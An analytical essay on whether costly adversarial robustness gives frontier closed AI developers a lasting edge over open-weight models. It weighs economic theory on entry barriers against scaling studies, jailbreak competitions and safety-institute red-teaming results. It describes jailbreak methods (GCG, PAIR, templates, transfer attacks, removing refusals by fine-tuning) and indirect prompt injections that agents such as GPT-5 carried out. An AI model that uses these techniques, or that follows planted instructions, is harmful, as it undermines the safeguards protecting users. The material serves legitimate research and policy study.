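# Does the cost of making AI models robust entrench frontier developers over open-weight models?

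## The claim and what it assumes

Companies that build highly capable AI models either keep them on their own computers and sell access, or publish them for anyone to download. Both groups train their models to refuse dangerous requests, such as for help with a biological weapon, but people keep finding ways around the refusals. One argument in AI governance holds that good protection against those people is expensive and works best for a company that keeps its model on its own computers. If governments or customers required such protection, the largest closed developers would gain a lasting advantage over everyone else, and safety would become a barrier to entry, whether or not anybody intended it. By July 2026, Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, had responded in *Our position on open-weights models* to the accusation that the company wanted to ban downloadable models to protect its business.

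### Weights, release and attacks

An AI model consists mostly of numbers called weights, which training adjusts until the model produces useful output. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), but anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run it. A closed model is one whose weights stay with the developer, so other people can use it only through the developer's service. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. A frontier developer is a company that trains models at or near the highest capability available at the time. A host runs a model on its own machines and serves it to users, whether or not it trained the model.

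Bengio and colleagues describe a range of release options, from models that nobody outside the company can use, through models inside a chat application, models that other programs can call over the internet, and models that customers may also adapt on the developer's machines, to models whose weights people can download, such as Meta's Llama 4 or DeepSeek's R1. Many people call downloadable models "open source", which usually overstates how open they are. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point out in *Beyond the Binary* that most publishers of weights hold back the training data or the full code. The weights matter most for misuse, because a person needs them to change how the model behaves.

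The usual way to change a finished model is fine-tuning, which means training it a little further on extra data. Developers fine-tune models to refuse harmful requests, but someone who has the weights can fine-tune the refusals away. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse, and using one doesn't require access to the weights. For instance, a jailbreak might put the request in a language that was rare in the training data, or split a harmful task into innocent-looking questions. A universal jailbreak works across most requests in a domain.

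Robustness is how well a model keeps to its intended behaviour when someone tries to make it misbehave. Researchers often measure it by the attack success rate, the share of attempted attacks that work. To improve robustness, developers use adversarial training, in which they construct attacks against their own model, train the model to handle them, and then attack it again. Each round takes computing power to find the attacks and train the model.

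### Two meanings of "barrier to entry"

Economists disagree about what counts as a barrier to entry, and the disagreement matters for this argument. In the 1950s, Joe Bain defined a barrier as anything that lets established firms keep earning more than a normal profit (the return just sufficient to keep a firm in business) without attracting new competitors. A decade later, George Stigler defined it more narrowly as a cost that a newcomer must bear and that established firms did not. *Barriers to Entry in Antitrust Analysis* (McAfee and Mialon, 2004) describes how this confusion spread to American courts. In 1984, one appeals court treated the need for a large capital outlay as a barrier in a case against AT&T, and in 1986 another applied Stigler's test and found no barriers in the insurance business.

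The cost of robustness can keep a newcomer out of a market even if the established firm faced the same cost. Suppose, hypothetically, that one developer has a market to itself and earns $900 million from it before paying for robustness. Making the model robust costs $450 million in computing power, staff and outside testers, which the developer cannot recover if it leaves the market. An equally skilled newcomer could reach the same standard for the same $450 million. But competition between the two would lower prices, and each would earn only $400 million before paying for robustness. The newcomer would lose $50 million, so it stays out, and the established firm keeps its $450 million profit.

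Bain would find a barrier here, but Stigler would not, since both firms bear the same cost. The proportions come from a model that Schmalensee (2004) uses in *Sunk Costs and Antitrust Barriers to Entry* to compare the two definitions. In that model's units, a monopolist earns 1/4, and if N newcomers join it, every firm earns 1/(N + 2)², which is 1/9 for a single newcomer. Entry is profitable only if the newcomer's unrecoverable cost is below that figure. If the established developer had released its model before the robustness rule existed and never paid the $450 million, Stigler would see a barrier too. The newcomer's decision would still be the same, because it depends on the newcomer's own cost and not on what the incumbent paid.

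The common reply that frontier developers also bear these costs therefore addresses Stigler's definition of a barrier to entry, but not Bain's. The claim that robustness entrenches frontier developers requires only Bain's definition, though Stigler's is closer to what people mean when they call a rule unfair.

McAfee and Mialon argue that large-scale production deters entry only when combined with another factor, such as customers who find it costly to switch supplier. The same would apply to large-scale defence. Carlton (2004), in *Why Barriers to Entry are Barriers to Understanding*, objects that both definitions concern only the long run, when what usually matters is how quickly entry brings down high prices. He notes that American merger guidelines count entry only if it is timely, for example within two years. Two years is a long time in AI, so a cost that only delayed rivals could give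 frontier developers much of the same protection as one that kept rivals out. Carlton also warns against inferring too much from a small number of firms, since fierce price competition can reduce their number just as barriers can.

### The argument in five premises

The argument is easier to test in pieces.

1. Robustness requires large models plus costly adversarial training. The technical root of this premise is a possibility that Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, raised, namely that sufficiently large, adversarially trained models might eventually cost more to attack than to defend. If that is right, a company that can afford only a small model cannot make up the difference by training it harder.

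2. Cheaper defences are no substitute. A company can leave its main model as it is and put a guard model around it, a separate and usually smaller model that screens what goes in or comes out. Cheaper still is a probe, a very small classifier that reads the main model's internal activity for signs of harmful content. Regulators and customers presumably care whether the whole system misbehaves, and much less which part of it stopped the attack. If small add-ons do the job, the expense in premise 1 is avoidable.

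3. Published weights cannot keep their safeguards. A person who has downloaded a model can fine-tune away its refusals, and can get past a guard model by simply not running it. Bengio and colleagues add that release is irreversible, since nobody can call back the copies. "Cannot" is stronger than the argument needs, though. It would be enough if the people whom the law or the buyer worries about could remove the safeguards cheaply. Researchers call the effort that removal takes tamper resistance, and it comes in degrees.

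4. Laws or buyers make robustness a condition of release or sale. A legislature could demand that developers test their models against attack before release. Buyers might get there without a law. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models firms that build products on someone else's AI model and bear costs when it is unsafe, which lets the provider charge them more for a safer one. The two sources of pressure may not ask for the same thing. A bank wants its customer-service system to withstand manipulation by customers, and has little commercial reason to care whether a stranger can retrain another copy of the model to help with a pathogen. That second worry belongs to governments, and the economic model leaves catastrophic risks out.

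5. The cost of meeting that condition falls harder on open-weight developers. Bommasani, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models*, argued early on that rules which do not distinguish open from closed developers can still "yield asymmetric compliance burdens". Their example is a law that makes developers liable for whatever people generate with a model or its modified versions. A closed developer can restrict what its users do, and a publisher of weights cannot. A more ordinary mechanism concerns fixed costs, which do not grow with the amount sold and so weigh less on a larger seller. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026), a study of the political economy of responsible AI, cites earlier work finding that the cost of compliance can reinforce concentration. That mechanism hurts small firms of every kind. It hurts publishers of weights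 in particular only if they have less revenue from the model to set against the bill, which is plausible for a company that gives the model away, but needs showing.

The conclusion is that frontier developers become entrenched, meaning that rivals can no longer compete away their profits, or can do so only much later than otherwise.

The premises describe two separate advantages. Premises 1 and 2 together favor large developers, while premise 3 favors developers that keep their weights private. Premise 3 could be true even if robustness were cheap, so someone could reject premise 1 and still believe that a robustness requirement would drive out open-weight models. If researchers instead found safeguards that kept working after a model's weights were published, small developers might still fall behind for lack of money while a large developer that published its weights suffered no harm. Both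 advantages depend on premise 4, because without it a developer that skipped the expense of robustness could compete at a lower cost.

### Size and control are different advantages

A developer's gains from being large are different from its gains from serving its own model, though discussions of the subject often conflate them. Two hypothetical comparisons show the difference.

Suppose two developers of equal size train identical models with the same amount of adversarial training. One keeps its weights private, and the other publishes them. On release day the two models resist jailbreaks equally well. A month later somebody posts a universal jailbreak online. The closed developer can change its filters for every user at once, search its logs for people who used the jailbreak, and close their accounts. The open-weight developer can do the same on its own service, if it runs one, and it can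 release a repaired version of the weights. But anyone who has a copy of the old weights can keep using it.

The gap between these two companies is the hosting advantage, which is the defence a developer gains by serving the model itself, so that it can monitor use, patch faults and cut off access. Size plays no part in it. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, lists much the same powers and adds shutting a system down entirely. OpenAI comes close to being both developers at once, since it sells access to closed models and in August 2025 also published the weights of two others. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) warns that after release the company can neither add protections against determined attackers nor revoke their access, and that some businesses running the models will have to rebuild the protections that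 come with OpenAI's own service.

Some closed developers give up part of this advantage by letting customers fine-tune their models. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) note in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that this too can undo safeguards. But the developer still holds the weights, and can inspect the customer's training data or refuse the job.

The other comparison is between two companies that host the same open-weight model, one with a hundred times as many customers as the other. Neither trained the model, and the weights are identical, so the model itself is equally robust at both. Both companies can filter requests, keep logs and ban users, but the larger one spreads the cost of a guard model and a team of abuse analysts over far more revenue, and it sees more attacks it can learn from. This is a scale advantage, meaning any gain in defence that a developer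 gets from larger models, more computing power or more revenue. Here it comes from revenue alone, and the same reasoning applies to hosts that don't develop models.

The comparison of hosts also shows that the power to monitor users and cut them off belongs to whoever runs the machines. Kapoor and colleagues distinguish between open-weight models run on the user's own hardware, on general cloud services, and on specialised model-hosting platforms such as Together or Amazon Bedrock. The specialised platforms know which models they are running, so a developer could arrange some monitoring with them. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) similarly treats hosts as a separate point of oversight, and suggests that they might publish regular reports on how widely people use each model. But a user whom both hosts have banned can still download the weights and run them privately, if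 he has the hardware and the skill.

### Three kinds of rival

A small closed entrant keeps its weights private and serves its own model, so it can patch, monitor and ban as a frontier developer can, but it lacks scale. Its prospects depend on premises 1 and 2, and on how heavy the fixed costs of compliance are for a firm with few customers. Premise 3 does not apply to it. A rule that made publishing weights difficult might even help such a company by removing competitors whose models are free to download.

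A large laboratory that publishes its weights is in nearly the opposite position. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that, according to the news report *Anthropic Never Advocated For Ban on Open-Weights Models* (2026), rivals the offerings of Anthropic and OpenAI. A company able to train such a model can presumably also pay for a good deal of adversarial training. Its difficulty is premise 3, but unlike a small firm, it can stop publishing weights and sell access to its next model. The argument would then imply fewer open-weight models, but not fewer large laboratories. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026) also observe in *Unbundling AI Openness* that technology giants can use openness to entrench their own power.

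Other firms host or adapt weights that somebody else trained. An American start-up association puts the number of companies using open models in the hundreds. These firms don't pay for the original training, and rules aimed at the largest developers may not apply to them. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) makes this point about the European Union's AI Act, which presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Such a threshold works better for regulating those who train the most advanced models than those who adapt smaller ones. A firm exempt from the duty could still be harmed by it if the laboratory that supplies its weights stops publishing them. It could also benefit by adding good filters and monitoring to a free model and selling the more robust service, at least to customers who are content to let someone else run the model.

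## How robustness changes with model size and adversarial training

The premise that robustness requires a large model and expensive adversarial training is based mostly on one set of experiments. In the first published comparison on this scale, Howe and colleagues, most of whom worked at the safety research organisation FAR.AI, attacked language models that varied in size more than a thousandfold, before and after adversarial training. Larger models tended to be more robust, though less reliably than the premise requires, and adversarial training cost little compared with the model itself.

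### What size does on its own

The researchers used two families of models, Pythia and Qwen2.5. Pythia is a research family whose models share the same design and training text, so they differ in little besides size. Those in the study had from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters (weights). The Qwen2.5 models, which are newer and more capable, had from 0.5 billion to 14 billion.

Most of the experiments used the models as classifiers, which sort inputs into two categories instead of writing text. Each model learned a task from 20,000 examples, such as recognising spam or telling favourable film reviews from hostile ones. Two other tasks asked which of two conversations with an AI assistant was more helpful, or more harmless. Two artificial tasks asked whether two passwords matched and which of two words was longer. Classifiers suit this kind of study because an attack either flips the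 label or doesn't, and because even tiny models get most of these tasks right when nobody is attacking them. In the seventh task, which was closer to what people worry about, chat versions of Qwen2.5 received harmful requests and another model judged whether they complied. The smallest models were of limited use there, because only those with at least 3 billion parameters refused over 90% of the requests without an attack.

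Three automated attacks, RandomToken, GCG and BEAST, each added a short string to the input. RandomToken was a crude baseline. GCG was the strongest and requires access to the model's weights. An attack counted as successful only if the model had handled the same input correctly before the attack.

Without adversarial training, the effect of size on robustness depended on the task. On film reviews, the GCG attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, a Pythia model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million. On the word-length task, size made no visible difference. Larger Qwen2.5 classifiers seemed more robust on film reviews and harmlessness, but not on spam. *Will Scaling Solve Robustness?*, a FAR.AI talk about the study, calls these results "a mess" and the effect of size weak.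 Even in a favourable case, reducing attack success from about 90% to 10% took a thousandfold increase in size.

The harmful requests were an exception, with each larger model being more robust. Howe and colleagues think this is because the chat versions had already received safety training, and larger models learn from it more efficiently.

### The training loop

Adversarial training in the study began with a finished classifier and an empty pool of attacked examples. The researchers then repeated the same round many times:

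1. They attacked the current model on a random selection of its training examples, and added 200 attacked examples to the pool.
2. They put together a training set of 1,000 examples, at most 800 of them from the pool and the rest unaltered.
3. They trained the model on this set.
4. They saved a copy for later testing, and went back to attack the updated model.

Each round attacks the current model, so memorising the first batch of attacks isn't enough. As the pool of attacked examples fills, their share of each round's 1,000 training examples rises from 200 in the first round to 800 from the fourth round onward. Once the pool holds more than a round can use, the sampling favours attacks that are recent and still succeed. The attack also increases from 8 search steps to 64 during training, because the weak version seldom works on a partly hardened model. The researchers gave the smallest model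 60 rounds and the largest only 5, to spend a similar amount of compute at every size.

On several tasks, five rounds of adversarial training cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%. Further rounds cut it to below 5% for models of every size, and accuracy on ordinary inputs usually held steady or rose. The small models' success counts against a strong version of the premise, that only large models can become robust. Larger models that started with an advantage kept it, but training didn't widen it.

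### Fewer rounds, more compute

A larger model learns more from each attacked example, so it needs fewer rounds to reach a given level of robustness. But each example takes more compute to process. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for every token (a word or part of a word), so a model ten times the size needs ten times as much compute per example. The compute needed to search for attacks grows in the same proportion, because the search runs the model repeatedly.

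*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) quantifies this trade-off by reanalysing the study's public data with a preregistered method. It estimates how much training is needed to bring GCG's success rate on spam down to 10% and keep it there. As the number of parameters N grows, the number of training examples needed falls as N^-0.42, while the compute needed rises as N^0.60. A model ten times the size therefore needs about 38% as many examples and about four times as much compute.

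Adversarial training uses a smaller share of total compute as models grow. Every Pythia model was pretrained, the long first phase of training on general text, on the same 300 billion tokens, so its pretraining compute is proportional to its size. A model ten times larger therefore uses ten times as much pretraining compute, but only about four times as much compute for adversarial training. In Canale's reanalysis, adversarial training used about 0.3% of pretraining compute for the smallest model and 0.03% for the largest, which had 2.6 billion parameters.

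The exponent of 0.60 is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.42 to 0.78. The exponents for film reviews and password matching were lower, at 0.35 and 0.40. Canale also points out that the small models trained for more rounds, against attacks that strengthened more slowly, which probably inflated their costs and made the large models look better by comparison. The four smallest models shared one recipe, but the interval for those alone is -0.37 to 0.87, which is too wide to support a conclusion.

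### When both sides double their spending

Howe and colleagues also asked how the attacker's costs respond to the defender's. For each model they worked out how much compute GCG needs, per input, to reach a 2% success rate, and plotted it against the compute already spent on adversarial training. With both axes logarithmic, the trend for each model is roughly a straight line, which means that

A = c × D^s

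where A is the attack compute needed, D is the defence compute, c is a constant for the model in question and s is the slope of the line. If s were exactly 1, doubling D would double A, and neither side would gain from an equal increase in spending. For every model in the study, s was below 1.

If s were 0.7, a value chosen for easy arithmetic rather than measured, each doubling of D would multiply A by 2^0.7, or about 1.6. After ten doublings, the defender would be using 1,024 times as much compute as at the start, and A would have risen by a factor of 2^7, or 128. If the attacker's compute had also doubled ten times, its ratio to the compute needed for an attack would be 8 times what it was at the start. With s = 0.9, that ratio would only have doubled. The slope s therefore matters a great deal, and Howe and colleagues found that it was worse for the defender when the attack differed from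 the one used in training.

The two budgets cover different things, however. D is all the compute the developer spends on adversarial training, which happens once and covers every later input. A is the compute needed to attack a single input, so someone who wants a thousand separate harmful answers would have to spend it a thousand times, unless one jailbreak works for all of them. According to *Will Scaling Solve Robustness?*, the defender has to spend orders of magnitude more than the attacker, but frontier developers also have a lot more compute. This scale advantage means that a company with enough compute can stay out of reach of an attacker with a single graphics card, even if it loses ground with every doubling.

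### Could defence win at greater size?

The slope describes a single model, but Howe and colleagues noticed that the whole line also shifts in the defender's favour as models grow. If this continues, defence could become cheaper than attack. Premise 1 is based on this possibility.

Canale's figures help explain why that could happen. A GCG attack with a fixed number of steps takes the same share of pretraining compute at every model size, because each step runs the model under attack. The training needed to resist such an attack takes a smaller share as models grow. That share fell from 0.3% for the smallest model in the reanalysis to 0.03% for the largest, which was 340 times the size, so the ratio of defence compute to the compute for one attack fell about tenfold.

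On that trend, narrowing the gap by another factor of ten would take roughly another 300-fold increase in model size. If defence still cost ten times as much as a single attack at 2.6 billion parameters, the two costs would meet at around 800 billion parameters, which is a plausible size. If it cost a hundred times as much, they would meet at 260 trillion. Both starting gaps are hypothetical, and the prediction depends too heavily on the starting gap to be worth much yet.

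There are other reasons for doubt. The data come from classifiers of at most 12 billion parameters, so they apply most directly to guard models, which are often classifiers too. Public attack competitions and government red-teaming give more direct evidence about the much larger chatbots on sale today. Canale also found a hint (p = 0.06) that the cost of defence rises faster among the larger models. In a separate experiment, Canale trained Qwen2.5 models of up to 72 billion parameters to stop stating risky attitudes, such as a wish for power. Most of the advantage of size came from the small end of the range. *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* (Debenedetti, 2024), an earlier study of image recognition, found that extra compute brings smaller gains in adversarial training than in standard training.

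The most serious problem is unfamiliar attacks. Training against GCG did protect models of every size against the weaker BEAST attack. When Howe and colleagues moved the adversarial string from the end of the input to 90% of the way through, larger models kept most of their robustness, while smaller ones improved slowly or stopped improving. When they put the string at the beginning, no model of any size was reliably robust. Training against the crude RandomToken attack helped little against GCG. By Canale's count, no model trained this way reached the 10% target, and in the best results GCG still succeeded 15% to 35% of the time.

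Larger models generalise better, up to a point, but a developer can't protect a model against unforeseen attacks by spending more on defences against known ones.

### Models that write text

Size looks even less important in several studies from 2025 and 2026 that test chat models. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, measured how much compute it takes to jailbreak Qwen2.5 chat models of different sizes. They compared GCG with PAIR, in which another language model writes and revises the prompts, and with JailBroken, a set of ready-made templates. The table shows the average compute per prompt, in trillions of arithmetic operations.

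| Attack | Compute for 50% success, 0.5 billion parameters | Compute for 50% success, 7 billion parameters | Success within ten steps, 0.5 billion | Success within ten steps, 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 20.0 | 399.7 | 99% | 73% |
| PAIR | 15.5 | 38.9 | 99% | 97% |
| JailBroken | 8.2 | 22.8 | 99% | 94% |

GCG needed 20 times as much compute against the larger model, mostly because that model is about 15 times the size and GCG has to run it at every step. The templates needed less than three times as much and were hardly less effective, so an attacker who is free to choose will presumably use them. Attackers can also sometimes avoid running GCG on the large model. Ehghaghi and colleagues optimised strings on the model with 0.5 billion parameters and tried them on a different one with 8 billion, where they worked on 15% of the requests. The idea that attack might come to need more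 compute than defence assumes that the attacker's compute grows with the size of the target model, but templates and strings optimised on a smaller model avoid much of that growth.

How a model was trained made more difference than its size. Ehghaghi and colleagues compared versions of the 8-billion-parameter model Tulu 3 from four successive stages of training. The templates succeeded on every request against the first version, on 50% after the model had learned from example answers, and on 90% at the end of training, so later stages undid most of the gain. Extra safety training also had mixed results. It made the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 harder to break with PAIR (75% success instead of 98%) but easier to break with GCG (67% instead of 36%). Ehghaghi and colleagues think this is because the safety training used natural-language prompts, which GCG's strings don't resemble.

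*Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch et al., 2026) applied adversarial training to two chat models, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 with 14 billion. The GCG attack succeeded only 4% to 9% of the time against models trained with earlier versions of the method. A newer attack, which uses a different type of language model to write its prompts, succeeded against the same models 75% to 94% of the time.

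Hu and colleagues then used that prompt generator to add 16 varied prompts for each of 100 harmful behaviours to the training set. They counted a behaviour as a failure if any of five attacks worked. The failure rate was 36% for Llama 3 and 18% for Qwen2.5, compared with 77% and 75% for the best earlier method. Much of the improvement seems to come from the variety of the prompts. The newer attack succeeded against Llama 3 54% of the time when training used one prompt per behaviour, and 22% when it used 16.

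These are large gains, but the strongest attack in the test came from the same kind of generator as the training prompts, so an unfamiliar attack might succeed much more often. The two models also belong to different families, so the larger model's better result is only weak evidence that size improves robustness.

The training that made these models more robust also made them less useful. On a test of harmless requests that sound dangerous, Llama 3's score fell from 0.66 to 0.46 and Qwen2.5's from 0.75 to 0.46, though general knowledge barely changed. Earlier forms of adversarial training caused similar losses. Such losses may not be inevitable. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), Google's researchers dispute that adversarial training always makes models worse, but warn that more capable models aren't necessarily more secure. *Unifying Adversarial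 Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) studies models that score and rank texts. In these models too, training against one type of attack often failed to protect against others, but training against several types together protected them better and improved their ordinary performance.

Size might still matter indirectly, by making models more capable. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) tested more than 600 pairings in which one language model tried to talk another into harmful answers. The best predictor of success was the gap in capability between attacker and target, as measured by a general test of knowledge and reasoning. Attackers did well against targets no more capable than themselves, but their success dropped quickly against more capable ones. On the study's median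 curve, an attacker would succeed on about 31% of harmful requests against an equally capable target, while an attacker that scores 62% on the test would succeed on about 7% against a target that scores 82%.

This helps frontier developers only as long as attackers lack models of similar capability, and each strong open-weight release gives attackers a better model. Four early Llama models were also much harder to break than the trend predicted for their capability. Panfilov and colleagues think this was probably because Meta had tuned them heavily for safety. A developer with a middling model can apparently make it considerably more robust this way, if its customers will tolerate a model that refuses too often.

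Adam Gleave, a co-author of the FAR.AI study, had become relatively optimistic about defence by July 2026. The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* attributes this change to reasoning and better monitoring, but doesn't mention model size.

### What "costly" refers to

Howe and colleagues gave Pythia models adversarial training equal to 0.001% of their pretraining compute. On spam, this reduced an attack's success rate from half to less than 10%. The defender does this training once, and it used about as much compute as ten such attacks.

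Suppose pretraining a model costs $500 million. The compute for adversarial training would cost $5,000 at 0.001% of that, or $150,000 at 0.03%, the share Canale found for the largest model. If a chatbot needed a hundred times the larger amount, the compute would cost $15 million, or 3% of the cost of pretraining.

These numbers are not a reliable basis for a budget, because teaching a classifier to ignore a string of odd characters is a much narrower job than teaching a chatbot to withstand every way of asking for a weapon. The share of pretraining compute also depends on how much data the model was pretrained on. Howe and colleagues estimate that the larger Qwen2.5 models were pretrained on about 10.5 trillion tokens each, 35 times as many as Pythia, so the same adversarial training would be a 35 times smaller share for a Qwen2.5 model than for a Pythia model of the same size. On the other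 hand, GCG takes a lot of compute to find training examples. Hu and colleagues used a method that directly perturbs the model's internal representation of the text, which they describe as orders of magnitude more efficient. Even if the true share were far higher than 0.001%, adversarial training would remain a small part of the cost of a frontier model.

On this evidence, the large expense in premise 1 is the model itself. Frontier developers pay for that anyway to have something to sell, and so does any rival that trains its own model at the same level. A small closed developer would spend a larger share of its budget on adversarial training, but less money in total, and the compute seems unlikely to keep it out of the market. It might well lack a broad enough collection of attacks to train on, however. Finding new attacks takes skilled people and a steady supply of real attempts to study,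 and presumably costs about the same whether the model has one billion parameters or a trillion.

Rivals that build on open weights don't have to pay to train the large model either. Hu and colleagues, all at one German university, took two models that Meta and Alibaba had already trained, hardened them with 1,600 attack prompts and published the results. A start-up could do the same with the most capable open weights it can find. But anyone who downloads the hardened model can run the GCG attack against it directly, for as long as they like and without the developer noticing, which customers of a closed service can't do.

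## Whether bigger deployed models resist attack better

Tests of commercial models can't isolate the effect of size the way laboratory studies can, because the models also differ in age, training data and the effort their developers put into safety. The tests can still show whether the companies with the largest models also have the best-defended products, and so far that relationship looks weak.

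### Two public competitions

In March and April 2025, almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes by attacking AI agents, models that can act for a user, for instance by sending an email or buying something. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports the results for 22 models from eight companies. Participants made about 1.8 million attempts, of which more than 62,000 got an agent to break its rules. Attacks that came directly from the user succeeded in 5.7% of sessions. Indirect prompt injections, in which the attacker plants instructions in something the agent will read, such as a web page, succeeded in 27.1%.

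Size made little visible difference. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 is about ten times as large as GPT-4o and more capable, but Zou and colleagues found no proportional gain in robustness. Two smaller OpenAI models, o3-mini and o4-mini, are about equally capable, yet attacks succeeded much more often against one than the other. Across the whole group, more capable models did slightly better. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, helped judge the competition. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, found that scores on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, explained about 10% of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097).

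A second competition covered only indirect prompt injections. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes 272,000 attempts by 464 people against 13 models. In most scenarios an attack counted only if the agent did the harmful thing and gave the user no sign of it. Success rates ran from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The correlation between a model's GPQA score and the attack success rate was -0.31 (p = 0.3). If capability had no effect, a sample of 13 models would still show a correlation at least this strong about 30% of the time.

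The 95% confidence interval for the correlation of -0.31 runs from roughly -0.74 to 0.29, which includes both a strong protective effect and no effect. A correlation of that size would need about 40 models to be statistically significant. But the R² of 0.097 also corresponds to a correlation of 0.31 in size, and a third test found a similar relationship. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested planted instructions against 19 models working on long computer tasks, and found a correlation of -0.28 between attack success and scores on MMLU-Pro, a general test of knowledge and reasoning. Three weak results in the same direction make a small benefit from capability more likely than no benefit.

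A model's family and training recipe seem to affect its resistance to attack more than its raw capability does, as Dziemian and colleagues conclude. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Moonshot's Kimi K2 both score around 85% on GPQA, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi.

### Comparisons within one family

The Claude models seem to be the best evidence that larger models resist attack better. Attacks succeeded in 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5, 1.0% against Sonnet 4.5 and 1.3% against Haiku 4.5, so the more capable models resisted better. The more capable models are probably also larger, though Anthropic doesn't publish their sizes.

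The three Anthropic models may differ in the type or amount of safety training they received, as well as in size. They were also tested under different settings, with reasoning on for Haiku and off for Opus and Sonnet. Had Haiku run without reasoning, the gap would be wider if reasoning helps against these attacks and narrower if it hurts. The measured gap between Opus and Haiku is 0.8 percentage points, while Haiku did 7.2 points better than Gemini 2.5 Pro, despite presumably being the smaller model.

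Other model families show a less consistent pattern. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite resisted attack better than the older Nova 1 Premier, though its name suggests a smaller model. In a separate test by the networking company Cisco, attacks spread over several messages succeeded against Nova 2 Lite 7.89% of the time, the lowest rate among 15 models. Nguyen and colleagues found that larger Llama and Gemma models resisted planted instructions better than smaller ones, but that the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 did worse than the 14-billion-parameter version (25.7% against 20.9%).

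In that test, attacks succeeded 26.3% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5 but only 8.4% of the time against the much smaller GPT-5-Nano. GPT-5 often treated the planted instructions as part of the job and carried them out alongside the user's task, which it completed in 94.3% of the runs under attack. A more capable agent is better at following any instructions, including an attacker's, so some of the apparent robustness of weak models may just be an inability to do what the attacker asks.

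### How long it takes experts

The competition on indirect injections tested models without the filters that companies put around them, at the organisers' request. UK AISI tests the safeguards of frontier systems, including any filters, and by December 2025 it had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested, though the time this took varied. The table combines UK AISI's figures with those that Xander Davies, who works on its jailbreak testing, gave in a talk that month (Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*).

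| What differed | Shorter time | Longer time |
|---|---|---|
| Two leading systems released six months apart, biological misuse | 10 minutes | over 7 hours |
| One model, two types of request | 10 minutes (other harmful requests) | about 5 hours (biological misuse) |
| Recent models from different companies | about 30 minutes | about 5 hours |

The comparison within one model is the most useful for premise 1, because size and capability are the same and so can't explain the thirtyfold difference. Davies attributes it to companies' dedicated work on a narrow set of requests, such as building classifiers to detect biological misuse and doing extra training on that subject. The subject itself may also explain part of it, since UK AISI points out that a topic with few harmless uses is easier to block without annoying legitimate users.

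The increase from 10 minutes to 7 hours is harder to interpret. The 10-minute figure came from an attack that was already public, while the 7-hour figure required a new one, so the first developer might have gained a good deal just by fixing a known problem. Davies calls time "a pretty rough metric". Still, AISI judges overall that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on the effort and resources put into building, testing and deploying them. It also warns that a more capable system can be easier to attack if the weaker model monitoring it can't follow the conversation.

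Results from 2026 don't suggest that greater capability has solved the problem. The Decoder reported that AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but AISI could not verify the final version. For GPT-5.6, AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, some within hours, according to a summary of OpenAI's documentation by the security company Penligent. OpenAI reproduced and blocked those particular attacks. Six hours for a cyber jailbreak in 2026 and seven for a biological one in 2025 aren't directly comparable, and Davies says that attackers' methods keep improving. Defences could therefore have improved even if the time needed to break them stayed the same.

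### Four large developers, very different results

If a large developer's resources automatically made its models robust, the largest companies' flagship models should all be hard to break. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested four of these models for FAR.AI in July 2026. They randomly assembled 1,000 attacks from a collection of widely accessible techniques, and experts put together another 500. They counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if it worked on more than 75% of harmful requests in at least one of five areas, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks.

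Of the random attacks, 63 were universal jailbreaks for xAI's Grok 4.5 and 18 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, but none were for Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The expert attacks produced 385 universal jailbreaks for Grok, 231 for Gemini and none for the other two. Timm and colleagues estimate that finding a universal jailbreak by random search would cost an attacker about $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini. For Claude and GPT, they estimate more than $14,000, if such a jailbreak exists among these attacks.

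Google and xAI have ample computing power, so scale alone isn't enough to make a model resist attack. A newer model isn't always better defended than its predecessor. Grok 4.5 no longer had the biological weaknesses that experts had found in Grok 4.3, but it had as many or more weaknesses in the other four areas.

AISI's success against GPT-5.6 doesn't contradict the leaderboard. Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adapt to the target's responses, and they describe their standard as a minimum. A developer that meets it has dealt with the attacks that are easy to obtain.

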